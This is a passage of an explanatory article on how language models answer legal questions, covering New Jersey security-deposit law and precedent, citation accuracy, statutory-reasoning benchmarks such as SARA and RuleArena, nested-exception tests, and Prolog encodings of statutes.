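# Legal question answering by language models: nested conditions, precedent and the accuracy of citations

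## What a correct legal answer requires

Legal question answering by language models is the use of AI systems such as ChatGPT or Claude to find out what the law requires, permits or forbids in a given situation. These systems are trained on text and answer by generating one word after another. Lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer all ask them legal questions. A reply can read well and still be wrong in law. Its sources matter as much as its conclusion, because a court expects a legal argument to rest on authorities that the judge can look up.

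American lawyers commonly break legal reasoning into four steps: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and state the conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, builds on that scheme and treats recalling a rule and applying it as separate skills. For example, a lawyer could use the four steps to work out whether a New Jersey landlord may keep the security deposit of a tenant who moves out four months before a one-year lease ends and asks for the deposit back.

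### Finding the rule and testing its conditions

A correct answer must first identify the state, because American landlord and tenant law differs between states. Lawyers call the territory whose law and courts govern a dispute its jurisdiction. In 2004 a New York court, in *29 Holding Corp. v Diaz*, described "considerable confusion" in that state over whether a landlord must look for a new tenant after the old one leaves. New Jersey's highest court had settled the question for homes in 1977, but New York's legislature did not impose the duty by statute until 2019.

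A New Jersey statute (a written law passed by a legislature) covers the deposit. Section 46:8-21.1 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023) gives the landlord 30 days after "the termination of the tenant's lease" to return the deposit with the tenant's share of the interest, less any charges due under the lease, and to itemize the deductions. A tenant who sues successfully recovers double the money due.

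A careful reader first checks whether that text covers this tenant. According to the New Jersey Department of Community Affairs' *Security Deposit Bulletin* (2010), revised in 2022, the deposit law covers rented homes unless the owner lives in the building and it has no more than two rental units. Even then, the tenant can claim the law's protection by giving the landlord 30 days' written notice. This is a nested exception, meaning an exception that has its own exception. Someone who misses the second exception will wrongly tell a tenant who has given this notice that the law doesn't protect them.

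The tenant's reason for leaving also matters. A new job elsewhere is not an excuse, but the department's *Lease Information Bulletin* (2010) lists several grounds that can be, including a disabling illness with loss of income, a threat of serious physical harm from a named person, and "constructive eviction", where the landlord's wrongdoing or neglect has made the home unfit to live in. Each ground has its own conditions. A tenant who claims constructive eviction must first have told the landlord about the problem and allowed reasonable time to fix it. For a tenant who leaves under the state's Safe Housing Act to escape domestic violence, the deadline for the deposit is 15 business days instead of 30 days.

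The tenant's question contains none of these facts. A sound answer includes either a request for them or an explanation of how each would affect the result.

### What earlier decisions add

Suppose that the statute applies and the tenant had no lawful ground for leaving. The 30 days run from the lease's "termination", but the section does not say when a lease terminates if the tenant walks out. For a tenant who broke the lease, the 30 days do not start on the day of the move, and only case law, the law found in court decisions, shows why. That day is the natural guess, and a short public guide from the New Jersey Courts, *What Happens to the Residential Security Deposit*, also counts from it.

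The closest decision is *Mitchell v. First Real Estate Equities, Inc* (1996), from the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court. The tenant left without notice in early February, although the lease ran to June 1. The trial judge counted 30 days from the move, found the landlord late and awarded the tenant $758 in doubled damages. The Appellate Division reversed. The judges reasoned that moving out breached the lease but did not terminate it, and that termination came on March 3, when the landlord re-let the apartment and could calculate the loss. That loss was $680, made up of $620 for February and $20 a month for the three remaining months at a lower rent. The deposit with interest was $979, so the tenant was due $299. The court did not double this amount because he had sued before 30 days had passed since termination.

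*Mitchell* involved a landlord who found a new tenant quickly. The leading decision on landlords who do not try to find one is *Sommer v. Kridel* (1977), from the Supreme Court of New Jersey. James Kridel signed a two-year lease on an apartment, then wrote to the landlord before moving in that his engagement had ended and he could not pay. The landlord did not reply, turned away a woman who was ready to rent the same apartment, and let it stand empty for 15 months. The court ruled that a landlord who claims rent from a tenant who has left must make reasonable efforts to re-let the home and must prove those efforts.

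That ruling is the case's holding, the point of law that a court decides in order to resolve the dispute. The judges in *Sommer* also wrote that a tenant would ordinarily bear the landlord's reasonable re-letting costs, but this landlord had incurred none, so the remark did not affect the outcome. Lawyers call such a remark dictum, and a later court may consider it but does not have to follow it. In separate footnotes, the court left open whether the duty extends to business premises and stated that it did not decide Kridel's own claim for his deposit.

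Which courts must follow a decision depends on which court made it. New Jersey's trial courts sit below the Appellate Division, which sits below the state Supreme Court. A precedent, meaning an earlier decision used as a guide to a later one, is binding when a court must follow it and persuasive when the court may take it into account but need not follow it. In a companion case to *Sommer*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same opinion, the Appellate Division had called the old rule "unrealistic and uneconomic" because it rewarded landlords for leaving apartments empty. It still applied the rule because a 1934 decision of the state's former highest court, *Joyce v. Bauman*, required it. The Supreme Court was free to overrule *Joyce*, and did so to the extent that it conflicted with *Sommer*, meaning that courts were no longer to follow the earlier decision on those points. The Supreme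 Court also surveyed rulings from about a dozen other states, which were divided and only persuasive.

Not every decision from the right court is precedent. In *Central Jersey Properties, LLC v. Peng Shang* (2021), the Appellate Division considered a tenant who left with four months remaining on the lease, like the tenant in the example. A co-worker had offered to take over the lease at $1,625 a month, but the landlord insisted on a new one-year lease at $1,875. The trial court found this unreasonable, excused the four months' rent, deducted $987.94 for repairs from the $2,512 deposit and doubled the remainder to $3,048.12. The Appellate Division affirmed. The decision is very encouraging for the tenant in the example, but a notice on its first page states that the opinion does not "constitute precedent" and binds only the parties. A lawyer could use it to gauge how judges are likely to react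 but could not present it as controlling.

A lawyer may try to distinguish a precedent that looks unhelpful or that the other side relies on, arguing that it does not govern the new case because the facts differ in a way that matters. The Appellate Division distinguished a precedent in *Paullee Diogene v. Annmarie Johnson-Small* (2026), another unpublished deposit case. The tenant said he left because of a threatening neighbor and cited *Gottdiener v. Mailhot*, a 1981 decision in favor of tenants whose neighbor had made their home unfit for ordinary living. Although both cases involved bad neighbors, the judges pointed out that the earlier tenants had waited a reasonable time for the landlord to act, whereas Diogene had sent a notice ending the lease at once. The landlord kept a month's rent and the price of two smoke detectors from the deposit.

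These materials show that the landlord may deduct unpaid rent and the cost of damage beyond ordinary wear, and may keep the whole deposit if the sum properly owed is larger. Rent for the empty months counts only if the landlord made a reasonable effort to find another tenant, and what counts as reasonable depends on the facts of each case. If the landlord re-let the apartment, the 30 days run from the re-letting. *Mitchell* sets no date for an apartment that stays empty until the lease ends, so an answer that gave a firm deadline for that situation would go beyond the decision.

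Civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, give individual decisions less weight. Courts there start from a code enacted by the legislature, and a ruling does not usually formally bind other courts in later cases, although judges pay close attention to settled lines of decisions from the highest courts. Most research on language models and law uses American material, and Guha and colleagues acknowledge that skew in their own collection. Findings about applying a written rule probably carry over to other countries better than findings about precedent.

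### What a citation lets a reader check

Anyone who doubts the answer should be able to trace it to its source. A research guide from Boston College explains that legal citations follow a standard format so that a reader with access to a law library can find the source. The citation for the duty to re-let is *Sommer v. Kridel*, 74 N.J. 446, 457 (1977), and checking any part of it can reveal an error.

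| Part | In this citation | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Sommer v. Kridel* | Whether the decision printed at that place concerns these parties |
| Volume | 74 | Whether the volume exists and covers the stated year |
| Reporter | N.J. | Which series of published decisions to open; this one, New Jersey Reports, carries the state Supreme Court's |
| First page | 446 | Whether a decision begins there, and whether it is this one |
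| Pincite | 457 | Whether the exact page contains the point claimed |
| Year | 1977 | Whether later decisions or statutes may have changed the law |

The court needs no separate entry here because the reporter identifies it. The same opinion appears in the Atlantic Reporter, but that series covers several states, so a citation to it has to name the court, as in 378 A.2d 767 (N.J. 1977). The pincite saves the most work. In *Carisi v. Wax* (1983), a New Jersey trial judge took up the question about business premises and cited "456 n. 4", the footnote in which the Supreme Court had left it open.

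Small errors in a citation matter, and people make them too. The Department of Community Affairs' leaflet on leases describes the duty to re-let correctly but cites the 1977 decision as "74 N.J. Super. 446". That is the wrong series, the New Jersey Superior Court Reports, which publishes lower courts' decisions. Volume 66 of that series holds cases from 1961 and volume 80 holds cases from 1963, so volume 74 cannot contain a decision from 1977. The department's longer guide for tenants, *Truth in Renting*, has the correct reference.

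A citation can be accurate even when the case has been overruled. *Joyce v. Bauman*, 113 N.J.L. 438, is a real decision, and it supports the old rule that a landlord need not look for a new tenant. The New Jersey Supreme Court overruled it in 1977, but the citation doesn't show this. To find out, a reader has to search later decisions for how courts have treated the case.

### Where the model gets its law

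A model may answer the tenant under three arrangements. One is closed-book answering, in which it has no documents or search and relies only on what it learned in training. It must recall the statute and *Mitchell* and apply both, and it generates the citation word by word, like the rest of the reply. Because citations follow a regular format, an invented one can look exactly like a real one. The model also cannot recall decisions issued after its training data ends.

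Alternatively, the user supplies the legal text along with the question. The model then has to recall much less law and mainly has to apply it, so researchers use this arrangement to study application by itself. The answer also depends on what the user includes. If the user supplies only section 46:8-21.1, the model gets the word "termination" without any indication that a court has given it a special meaning.

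Commercial legal research products usually rely on retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before or while it answers. The model can then work from current text and link to it. But it still has to judge how much weight to give each document, and the search may miss *Mitchell*, return the courts' short guide instead, or bring up *Shang* without the notice on its first page.

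### Three ways to be wrong

Wrong rule application means that the rule is real but the result does not follow from applying it to the facts. The trial judge in *Mitchell* made this mistake while using the right statute. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal errors by language models, gives an example from federal procedure. Someone who has lost a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. There is a 30-day rule for appeals, but the period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

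A fabricated citation refers to a decision that does not exist, or joins the name of one case to the reference of another. This failure made the news when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed cases invented by ChatGPT. It is the easiest to detect, since looking up the reference is enough.

An answer misrepresents authority when it cites a real decision for something the decision does not say or support. This error is harder to catch. If a model told the tenant that *Sommer v. Kridel* entitles people who leave early to their deposit, the name, volume and page would all be correct, and the case is about a tenant who left early and wanted his deposit back. Only a reader who reached the fifth footnote would learn that the court never decided whether he was entitled to it. An answer also misrepresents authority when it presents a passing remark as a holding, or an unpublished opinion as binding.

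Taranukhin and Shwartz use a finer division of eight kinds of failure, which separates law from the wrong jurisdiction from law that is out of date. They argue that evaluators should check, for every consequential statement, whether the cited source exists, supports the statement, applies in that place, is current and has the rank the answer gives it. A model could pass all these checks by refusing to answer, but they count a blanket refusal as a failure too, because it withholds information that the law supports. Abstention, which means declining or saying that no available authority supports an answer, is right when the law is unsettled or a decisive fact is missing. A model can properly tell the tenant in New Jersey a good deal, provided it states the conditions.

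## Applying a rule with nested conditions and exceptions

One exception in New Jersey's deposit law has its own exception, so a reader can get the law wrong even with the text in front of them. Researchers test how well language models apply such rules by supplying the legal text with the question. On tax cases with clear facts, models did no better than guessing in 2020, but by 2026 roughly nine in ten of their answers were acceptable. Long chains of rules, missing facts and contradictory facts still cause errors that are easy to overlook.

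### Why having the full text is not enough

Tax law has most of the features that make statutes hard to apply. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduces SARA, a test built from nine sections of the US tax code, and counts these features. A section usually opens with a general rule and then lists exceptions. Even in the simplified text used for the test, 50 provisions contain an exception or a substitution. For example, section 63(f)(3) replaces "$600" with "$750" in two earlier paragraphs for certain unmarried people, so a reader who applies only the earlier paragraphs to them will use the wrong amount.

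A rule's terms are often defined in another section. Section 151(a) allows certain deductions "in computing taxable income", but taxable income is defined in section 63, which section 151(a) does not mention. Holzenberger and colleagues found 44 subsections that refer to another section without naming it, and 34 that name it. The provisions nest up to six levels deep. Ordinary words can also have special meanings. Under section 7703(a)(2), a person who is legally separated under a decree of divorce does not count as married.

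Applying a rule also requires the relevant facts. Sixty-two provisions depend on time, including one about whether a home was a child's main home for more than half the year. A parent who asks a model about their taxes may not think to mention how many months the child lived there.

### A benefit rule worked through

Suppose that a benefit is open to anyone who has lived in the country for five years. A person with less residence also qualifies if the authorities have granted them refugee status, unless the authorities later revoked it. Let A stand for five years' residence, B for a grant of refugee status and C for its revocation. The rule is then:

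eligible = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, five of which lead to eligibility. The last two columns show the results of two plausible misreadings.

| Five years' residence (A) | Refugee status granted (B) | Status revoked (C) | Correct result | If the reader stops when A fails | If C defeats everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
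| Yes | Yes | Yes | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible (wrong) |
| Yes | Yes | No | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Yes | No | Yes | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible (wrong) |
| Yes | No | No | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| No | Yes | No | Eligible | Not eligible (wrong) | Eligible |
| No | No | Yes | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
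| No | No | No | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |

A reader who stops as soon as the residence test fails gets only one row of the table wrong, which is 88% accuracy. But that row covers every applicant who needs the refugee route, so a reader can have a high average score and still fail every case that depends on the exception.

A reader who assumes that revocation cancels every route gets two rows wrong. Revocation cancels only the refugee route, so it should make no difference to someone with five years' residence. One row could not occur in real life, since nobody can revoke a status that was never granted, but the other describes long-term residents whose refugee status was revoked.

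Both misreadings deny the benefit to people who qualify. Overlooking C would instead approve a former refugee with too little residence.

An adviser can also use the formula to see which missing facts matter. Someone with six years' residence qualifies regardless of their refugee history. Someone with three years' residence and a grant of refugee status should be told that they qualify provided that the authorities have not revoked that status.

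### Tax cases and invented statutes

SARA contains 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the model has to decide whether a stated provision applies to a person. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote these in pairs, one where the provision applies and one where it does not, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. In the other 100, the model has to calculate how much tax someone owes, which can involve any of the nine sections. A law professor checked the yes-or-no cases. The researchers translated the statutes and facts by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and the program answered every case correctly. The questions therefore have definite answers, unlike many questions in legal work.

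Language models from 2020 scored between 47% and 55% on the yes-or-no test cases. Their scores barely changed when the researchers removed the statute, which suggests that the models were not using it.

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on the same 100 yes-or-no test cases. The best prompt, which included the statute, produced 71 correct answers, compared with 38 for the same prompt without the statute. Some mistakes came from matching a fact to the wrong line of text. In one case GPT-3 correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother, but applied the paragraph for "the father or mother" instead of the next one, which covers stepparents.

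GPT-3 had probably been trained on the tax code and reproduced parts of it incorrectly. To remove the influence of that training, Blair-Stanek and colleagues generated statutes out of nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" means any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", and each of those words is defined using two more nonsense words. When the researchers told GPT-3 that Alexis is a "portle", which is a kind of parkinse, and asked whether the subsection defining soultratessly applied to her, it incorrectly answered yes.

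These statutes contained no exceptions, yet GPT-3 answered only 78% of questions correctly on the simplest ones. Accuracy fell to 69% when each definition had four alternatives instead of two. In 2,204 of its 2,272 wrong answers on the nonsense-word versions, GPT-3 applied a provision that did not apply. Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference, so the legal layout did not cause the errors. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 100% on the simplest statutes, but only to 81% on statutes with three alternatives and three levels.

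Memorization is a greater concern with models newer than GPT-3, because SARA has been public since 2020. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could pick out the original wording of a SARA case from close paraphrases, and concluded that memorization had inflated some scores. They then changed amounts in the cases by up to 30%, changed numbers in the statutes, and recalculated the answers with Prolog. Models that answered directly were less stable on the altered versions than their original scores suggested.

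In one study's own runs on the original cases, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the yes-or-no questions and GPT-5.1 ranked first on the tax calculations. Among the earlier results collected in that study, DeepSeek-R1 reached about 92% on the yes-or-no questions, and GPT-5 gave the exact tax in 76% of the calculations. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) concentrates on the calculations because always giving the same answer earns half marks on yes-or-no questions but very little on dollar amounts.

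*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, September 2026) reports results for six models on 91 of the calculations, with the statute supplied. The share of acceptable answers depends on the margin of error the scorer allows. The figures for the 10% margin are averages of three runs, and those for the 1% margin come from one run.

| Model | Within 10% of the correct tax | Within 1% of the correct tax |
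|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 4.4% |

The top four models reasoned step by step before answering. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in their default settings, and the required format allowed only a number. Their scores show how badly a model can do on a long calculation without writing out the steps, but are little guide to how the same models would do if they could write them out. The 10% margin also counts an answer as correct when it is $1,900 out on a $20,000 tax bill, an error the taxpayer would not accept. None of the six was among the strongest models on sale by September 2026, so the table probably understates what the best could do.

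### How small errors add up

A tax calculation is a series of steps, and the final figure is usually right only if every step is. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and the steps are independent, it has about a 74% chance of getting ten steps right (0.97¹⁰) and about a 54% chance of getting twenty right. To get ten-step answers right 95% of the time, it would need to be correct on about 99.5% of individual steps.

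Real errors are not fully independent, because one misread fact can spoil several steps, and some mistakes leave the result unchanged. But the pattern is clear in *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a set of 816 problems based on 95 real rules about American Airlines baggage fees, player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and US income tax. Each model received the rules and had to work out a fee or a tax bill, or decide whether a transaction was allowed. The researchers scored the final answer, which rules the model used and, for the fees and taxes, whether it applied them correctly.

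On the easiest tax problems, GPT-4o used every relevant rule and applied 96.5% of the rules correctly, but only 42% of its final answers were right. On the hardest, which involved more tax forms, it used 91% of the relevant rules and applied 94.5% correctly, but got none of the 100 final answers right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, answered 72% of the easiest problems correctly but only 19% of the hardest.

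The rules that models missed most often were mainly those that apply only in some cases. For example, an airline's base fees apply to every passenger, but few passengers are affected by its rule for bags that are both overweight and oversize, which is to charge only the higher of the two fees. One model wrongly added a $200 overweight fee to a $30 oversize fee and charged $230. Models also confused similar rules, such as two NBA salary exceptions that apply to teams on opposite sides of a spending limit.

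Adding irrelevant rules also lowered accuracy, so pasting an entire legal code into a chatbot can make its answers worse. A worked example helped on easy problems but not on the hardest. With one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on the easiest tax problems but stayed at zero on the most difficult.

All of these models date from 2024, and the newer SARA scores suggest that current ones would do better. *RULEARENA* is still useful for its separate scores, because final answers alone don't show whether a model missed an exception or made a subtraction error. *DeonticBench* (2026) combines the airline problems and SARA with housing and immigration cases.

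### When the facts are missing or contradict each other

The tests described so far mostly supply all the facts that the rule needs, but people asking for advice often leave some out. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) built a test around such questions in *Conditional QA*, using 652 public policy documents from the UK government's website. Crowd workers saw only the table of contents and opening passage of a document, then described a situation and asked a question about it. Other workers read the full document and recorded every possible answer with its conditions. Of the 3,427 questions in the final set, 803 have at least one answer that depends on a fact the person did not give.

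In one example, Ann's husband has died of cancer and she asks whether she can get help with the funeral costs. As his wife, she meets the relationship requirement. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but may be no if another close relative of her husband is in work. A flat "yes" leaves out these conditions.

Sun and colleagues multiplied the score for each answer by a score for its conditions, which falls when a system misses a condition or adds an unnecessary one. A correct answer with one of two required conditions, and no unnecessary ones, earns about two-thirds of the marks. The best system of 2021 got 64.9% of yes-or-no questions right, only slightly better than the 62.2% for always saying yes. With conditions included, it scored 49.1%. The systems did best overall when they never stated a condition, because their wrong guesses lost more marks than their right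 ones gained.

People scored 91.4% on yes-or-no answers and 82.3% when the conditions were also scored. On questions with conditional answers, they scored only 48.3% for the answer and conditions together, compared with 4.7% for the best system. The human sample was only 80 questions and the participants had little training, but the result suggests that careful readers often disagree about which conditions an answer needs to include.

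Newer published results still don't cover current models. *KGCaRe* (Verma, Sarkar and colleagues, August 2026) reports scores for GPT-4o and three other older models on a separate set of 271 questions from the same collection. Given the documents in an ordinary text prompt, GPT-4o scored 82 out of 100 on yes-or-no questions and 48 on conditional ones. The best of the more elaborate methods tested with GPT-4o raised the conditional score only to 52. These results cannot establish how well a late-2026 model would do, but they show that a good yes-or-no score is weak evidence that a model will state the conditions on its answers.

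Sadowski and Chudziak tested newer models on a simpler skill, recognizing when a question has no reliable answer. They removed a necessary amount, such as a taxpayer's income, from some SARA cases and told the models to return an empty answer if the facts did not determine the tax. The four models with high accuracy generally returned an empty answer for these cases. Fewer than 2% of their responses matched the answer to the original, complete case.

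The researchers also added contradictions to cases, such as a sentence saying that a couple files jointly when the case already says they file separately. Across 108 such cases, the four models declined to answer at most 15% of the time, and three of them less than 5%. Between 63% and 76% of the time, they returned the tax for the original case without noting the contradiction. In one example, GPT-5 mini gave $6,621 both before and after the contradiction was added.

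Yet the same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. Sadowski and Chudziak then added this check as a separate request and discarded the tax figure whenever the model reported a conflict. Across all six models, the combined system declined to answer 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, while lowering accuracy on sound ones by at most 5.1 percentage points. A user can copy the method by asking about the facts before asking for the answer. It will still miss some conflicts, since the same model handles both requests and may misread the same sentence twice.

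### Exceptions to exceptions

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) is the most direct test of nested exceptions. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which sells a rule engine as an alternative to having a language model apply the rules, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models fail at this. They published their scenarios, prompts and results so that others can repeat the tests.

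Researchers wrote 225 scenarios in four areas. Two cover the British citizenship requirements for knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and English language (43). The other two use an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews (68) and an invented insurance policy for construction projects (58). Each model received the full rules and a list of facts, and had to decide whether the person or claim qualified. The researchers ran most scenarios three times and took the majority answer. They did not test every model in all four areas.

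The citizenship rules offer several alternative routes but little nesting, and the strongest models got all of those scenarios right. The spacecraft law is more complicated:

- An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt from that requirement.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

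This is the benefit rule with one more route, A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D, where D stands for 1,000 flight hours. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft scenarios right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 and GPT-5-mini got 51. Every mistake in this first round was a false denial. For example, both Claude models rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence in all three runs, although the last exemption covers this applicant. They seemed to treat the exemption for experience as dependent on age.

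Simpson and colleagues then ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed, and it got none of the 70 attempts right. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be below about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. The attempts cover only seven problems, so they don't measure how common such problems are. Asking again, or taking a vote among repeated answers, would not have helped with these seven, and a person who got the same answer ten times might well have become more confident in it.

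To fix the errors, the researchers next changed the prompt, telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. False denials by Claude Opus 4.6 fell from seven to four, but false approvals rose from zero to 20, and correct answers fell from 61 to 44. The model now approved people with 499 flight hours when the law required 500, and applied the age exemption to orbital missions. In the benefit example, this would be like overlooking C instead of B.

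Simpson and colleagues recorded results for only this one improved prompt, so they have not shown that every prompt would fail. They have announced tests of three others, including one that splits the rule into separate questions, but have not yet run them. The damage also varied greatly between models, and GPT-5.4 made only one error with the new prompt. The result is still a good reason to test a corrective instruction on people who should fail as well as on people who should pass.

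### Failures that disappeared

In April 2026 the researchers repeated the tests under the same model names. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, up from 61, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 had missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March, but in April it got all of them right, along with 16 new ones.

Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to silent updates by the companies that run the models. That is plausible, because a provider can change a model without renaming it or telling users. The researchers say they used the same prompt and testing software in both months, but they also found serious faults in their earlier testing. They first reported that GPT-5.3 got 3 of 11 difficult insurance scenarios right, then corrected the score to 7 after discovering that their software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a finding that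 GPT-5.4 did badly when set to reason only briefly, after a repeat gave 11 correct answers out of 11 and they could find no script that had produced the original figure. An outsider therefore cannot be sure how much of the change between March and April came from the models.

Under either explanation, a published error rate describes a particular model, prompt and date. A law firm that tested a model in March could not assume that the results, good or bad, still held in April.

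Because the strongest models had nearly solved the original scenarios, the researchers wrote 20 harder ones about the insurance policy. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly and 19 in its default setting, without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. All but GPT-5.4 with brief reasoning wrongly approved the same claim, which involved damage done in order to reach a defective part. A rule for large projects restores cover for such damage, but this claim had already failed an earlier condition. Twenty scenarios written to be difficult cannot give a general error rate, but they show that models can also err by approving claims they should reject, even with the original prompt.

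The answer key also has limits. Doake, an immigration solicitor, wrote the citizenship scenarios, but Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance ones, and no insurance specialist has checked them. The researchers also added 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, so the set is harder than a random selection.

### How good is the competing rule engine?

In the Aethis product, a language model first translates the legal text into formal rules. A solver, a program that evaluates logical conditions exactly, then applies them to the facts. The solver gives the same answer every time and always treats D as a separate route from B.

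The engine matched the answer key on all 225 scenarios, but the researchers had given it finished rules prepared in advance, and they used those same rules as the standard for correct answers. The perfect score confirms that the engine carries out its instructions, but it does not measure whether a language model can translate a statute into rules correctly, which Simpson and colleagues describe as the harder problem.

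They therefore ran a second comparison on nine tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests that other researchers had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and extracted the relevant facts, and the engine applied the rule. The table compares this combination with three models working alone.

| Tasks | Cases | Engine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
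|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen by the researchers | 99 | 96 (97.0%) | 75 (75.8%) | 88 (88.9%) | 89 (89.9%) |
| Six drawn at random | 850 | 804 (94.6%) | 796 (93.6%) | 791 (93.1%) | 506 (59.5%) |
| All nine | 949 | 900 (94.8%) | 871 (91.8%) | 879 (92.6%) | 595 (62.7%) |

Across all nine tasks, the engine leads each model by more than chance would easily explain. But its big advantage over the Claude models comes from the first three tasks, which Simpson and colleagues chose because they suited the engine. Each has a rule with several separate conditions, such as the test for hearsay evidence. The researchers also adjusted the engine's guidance for these tasks using cases that later counted toward the score.

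On the six random tasks, the engine beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8 cases out of 850 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 13, but neither lead is statistically significant. Its large lead over GPT-5.4 comes mainly from the prompt. On one task, which asks whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 304 times out of 308. Removing the sample questions from the prompt raised its score on the 154 cases used for the comparison from 83 to 143, compared with the engine's 150. The researchers did not repeat this check on the other tasks.

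The comparison therefore addresses only part of the concern about commercial interest. Outsiders wrote the tasks, and the random draw was a fair test whose results the researchers reported in full, including those that did not favor their product. But most of the random tasks involve classifying a single clause, so they barely test nested exceptions. The researchers selected and tuned for the tasks with more complicated rules. To address the rest of the concern, an independent team would need to choose new statutes with several layers of exceptions, have lawyers write the answers, and let the engine produce its own rules from the text. If the translation left out the exemption for experienced pilots, the engine would reject every experienced pilot who had no other way to qualify, just as consistently as Claude Opus 4.6 did in March.

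## Choosing how the model works through a statute: prose, search or code

A language model can read a whole statute and reason about it in prose, look up provisions with search tools as it needs them, or translate the rules and facts into code for another program to run. No method has been best for every kind of problem. Prose is the simplest choice for a single question, and search tools have helped strong models with long calculations. Code has done best on tax cases where people translated the statute by hand and the model translated only the facts.

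### A statute written as a program

People wrote statutes as code long before language models were applied to them. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, the language that SARA's designers later used for their tax cases. They chose this Act partly because it was so new that no court decisions had yet complicated its meaning.

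A Prolog program is a list of rules and facts, and Prolog works out which conclusions follow from them. The refugee benefit from the previous section can be written as two rules, with four more lines for the facts about three applicants.

| Prolog | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `eligible(X) :- resident_five_years(X).` | Any person X is eligible if X has five years' residence. The symbol `:-` means "if". |
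| `eligible(X) :- refugee(X), \+ revoked(X).` | X is also eligible if X has a grant of refugee status and the program cannot show a revocation. The comma means "and", and `\+` means "cannot show". |
| `resident_five_years(ana).` | Ana has five years' residence. |
| `refugee(ben).` | Ben has a grant of refugee status. |
| `refugee(carl).` | Carl has one too. |
| `revoked(carl).` | The authorities revoked Carl's status. |

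If a user asks whether Carl is eligible, the software tries the first rule and finds no record of five years' residence. It then tries the second, finds both the grant and the revocation, and returns no. Ben qualifies under the second rule. Ana qualifies under the first, so a revocation could not affect her.

Sergot and colleagues used the same structure for section 11 of the act, which bars certain people from gaining citizenship under a general rule "unless" a further condition holds. They wrote the bar as a separate rule with its own exception. The last condition of the general rule is that the program cannot show that the bar applies.

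The symbol `\+` means that the program has no record of a revocation, not that the authorities left someone's status in place. If a clerk entered other people's revocations but forgot Carl's, the program would report him as eligible without any warning. Logicians call treating whatever the program cannot show as false the closed-world assumption. It is reasonable for a complete official register but risky for a question from a member of the public, who may not have mentioned the revocation.

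The act's rule on abandoned babies shows how this can go wrong. The law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. A straightforward translation into code would find no record that the unknown parents qualified, treat them as not qualifying, and deny the baby citizenship. Sergot and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the act's purpose. They avoided the problem by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, and only after someone had identified both parents.

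A program can also keep track of missing information. Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, had a model list the conditions in a document and mark each one as met, contradicted or not mentioned. Python code then worked out which unmentioned conditions could still change the answer. On the UK policy questions described earlier, GPT-3.5 got a combined score of 61 for answers and conditions with this method, compared with 55 when it reasoned step by step in prose.

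### Prose against code on hard cases

Newer models can write the Prolog themselves, and *DeonticBench*, released in April 2026, tests whether this works better than prose. It has 6,232 tasks: 5,314 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, 376 SARA tax cases, 300 questions about airline baggage fees and 242 immigration appeals. For each task, the model receives the rules and facts, then either answers directly or writes a complete Prolog program, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

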